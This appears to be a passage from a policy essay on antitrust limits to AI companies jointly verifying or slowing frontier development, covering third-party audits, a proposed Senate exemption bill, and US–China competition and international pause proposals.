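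Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that existing avenues leave companies more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

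Guidance has a serious gap, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit. Just Security points out that in 2014 the agencies issued reassuring guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still had to pass a law the next year. People who helped develop a similar proposal for AI wrote the article, so it is not neutral, but the precedent supports its argument. A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe either. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

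### Agreeing to verify without agreeing to slow down

Agreeing to verify probably carries less legal risk than agreeing to slow down, because a company can open its records to an auditor without developing or selling any less. Felstead considers a middle option where each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products. An auditor who only reported on compute would not have that effect.

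The risk returns once the companies also share a limit. Felstead observes that verification, penalties for defecting and other features that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement. A contract to check that four rivals each keep capabilities research below 15% would greatly help a plaintiff prove they had agreed on that limit.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, makes a similar distinction. It would let companies exchange information about certain serious AI risks without notifying anyone, but require them to give the Justice Department written notice before jointly delaying or limiting development. In either case, a company claiming the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks.

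The bill's protection for exchanging information does not cover information about prices or costs. This matters for compute verification because cloud bills contain cost information and workload logs show where a company is investing. Companies would be safer giving these records to an auditor than to one another, and having the auditor publish only whether past statements were accurate.

Antitrust risk is therefore greatest for conditional adoption, in which a company accepts a limit only if its competitors do. Without government involvement, this is the best way to spare any company from having to go first. A company that accepts a limit on its own faces little legal risk, and Felstead expects most of the antitrust problem to disappear if a statute requires the limit.

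### Developers outside a US arrangement

Chinese developers could keep advancing while US companies held back. The technology investor David Sacks argued in August that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune). Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, has testified that the US lead over foreign models shrank from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs (Just Security).

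Distillation also makes Chinese progress depend on American progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models or algorithms to copy. For a six-month lead, this implies that Chinese progress would fall to half its former speed.

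Some proponents of slowing AI development in the US consider it worthwhile even if China does not join. China might follow for its own safety, and if it came close to overtaking the US, US companies could speed up again. These companies also cannot yet protect their models from state hackers, so if they race ahead, China could steal the results. Slowing down while improving security might leave the US with a larger lead when the most dangerous capabilities arrive. The argument depends on companies using the time to improve security, and on the government noticing soon enough if the lead is disappearing.

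MIRI's researchers are less satisfied with domestic action. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a US pause alone might gain around six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the 70-day example. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Lifland and colleagues also think an international agreement could gain far more time, perhaps decades instead of a year.

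The objection about China applies much more to limits on training than to verification, since an audited US developer can keep training. The Chinese government would not trust an auditor accredited by the US government, so a treaty would need stronger tools. But domestic audits would let US companies learn how long the checks take and how often they wrongly flag an honest developer, before a false alarm could break a treaty.
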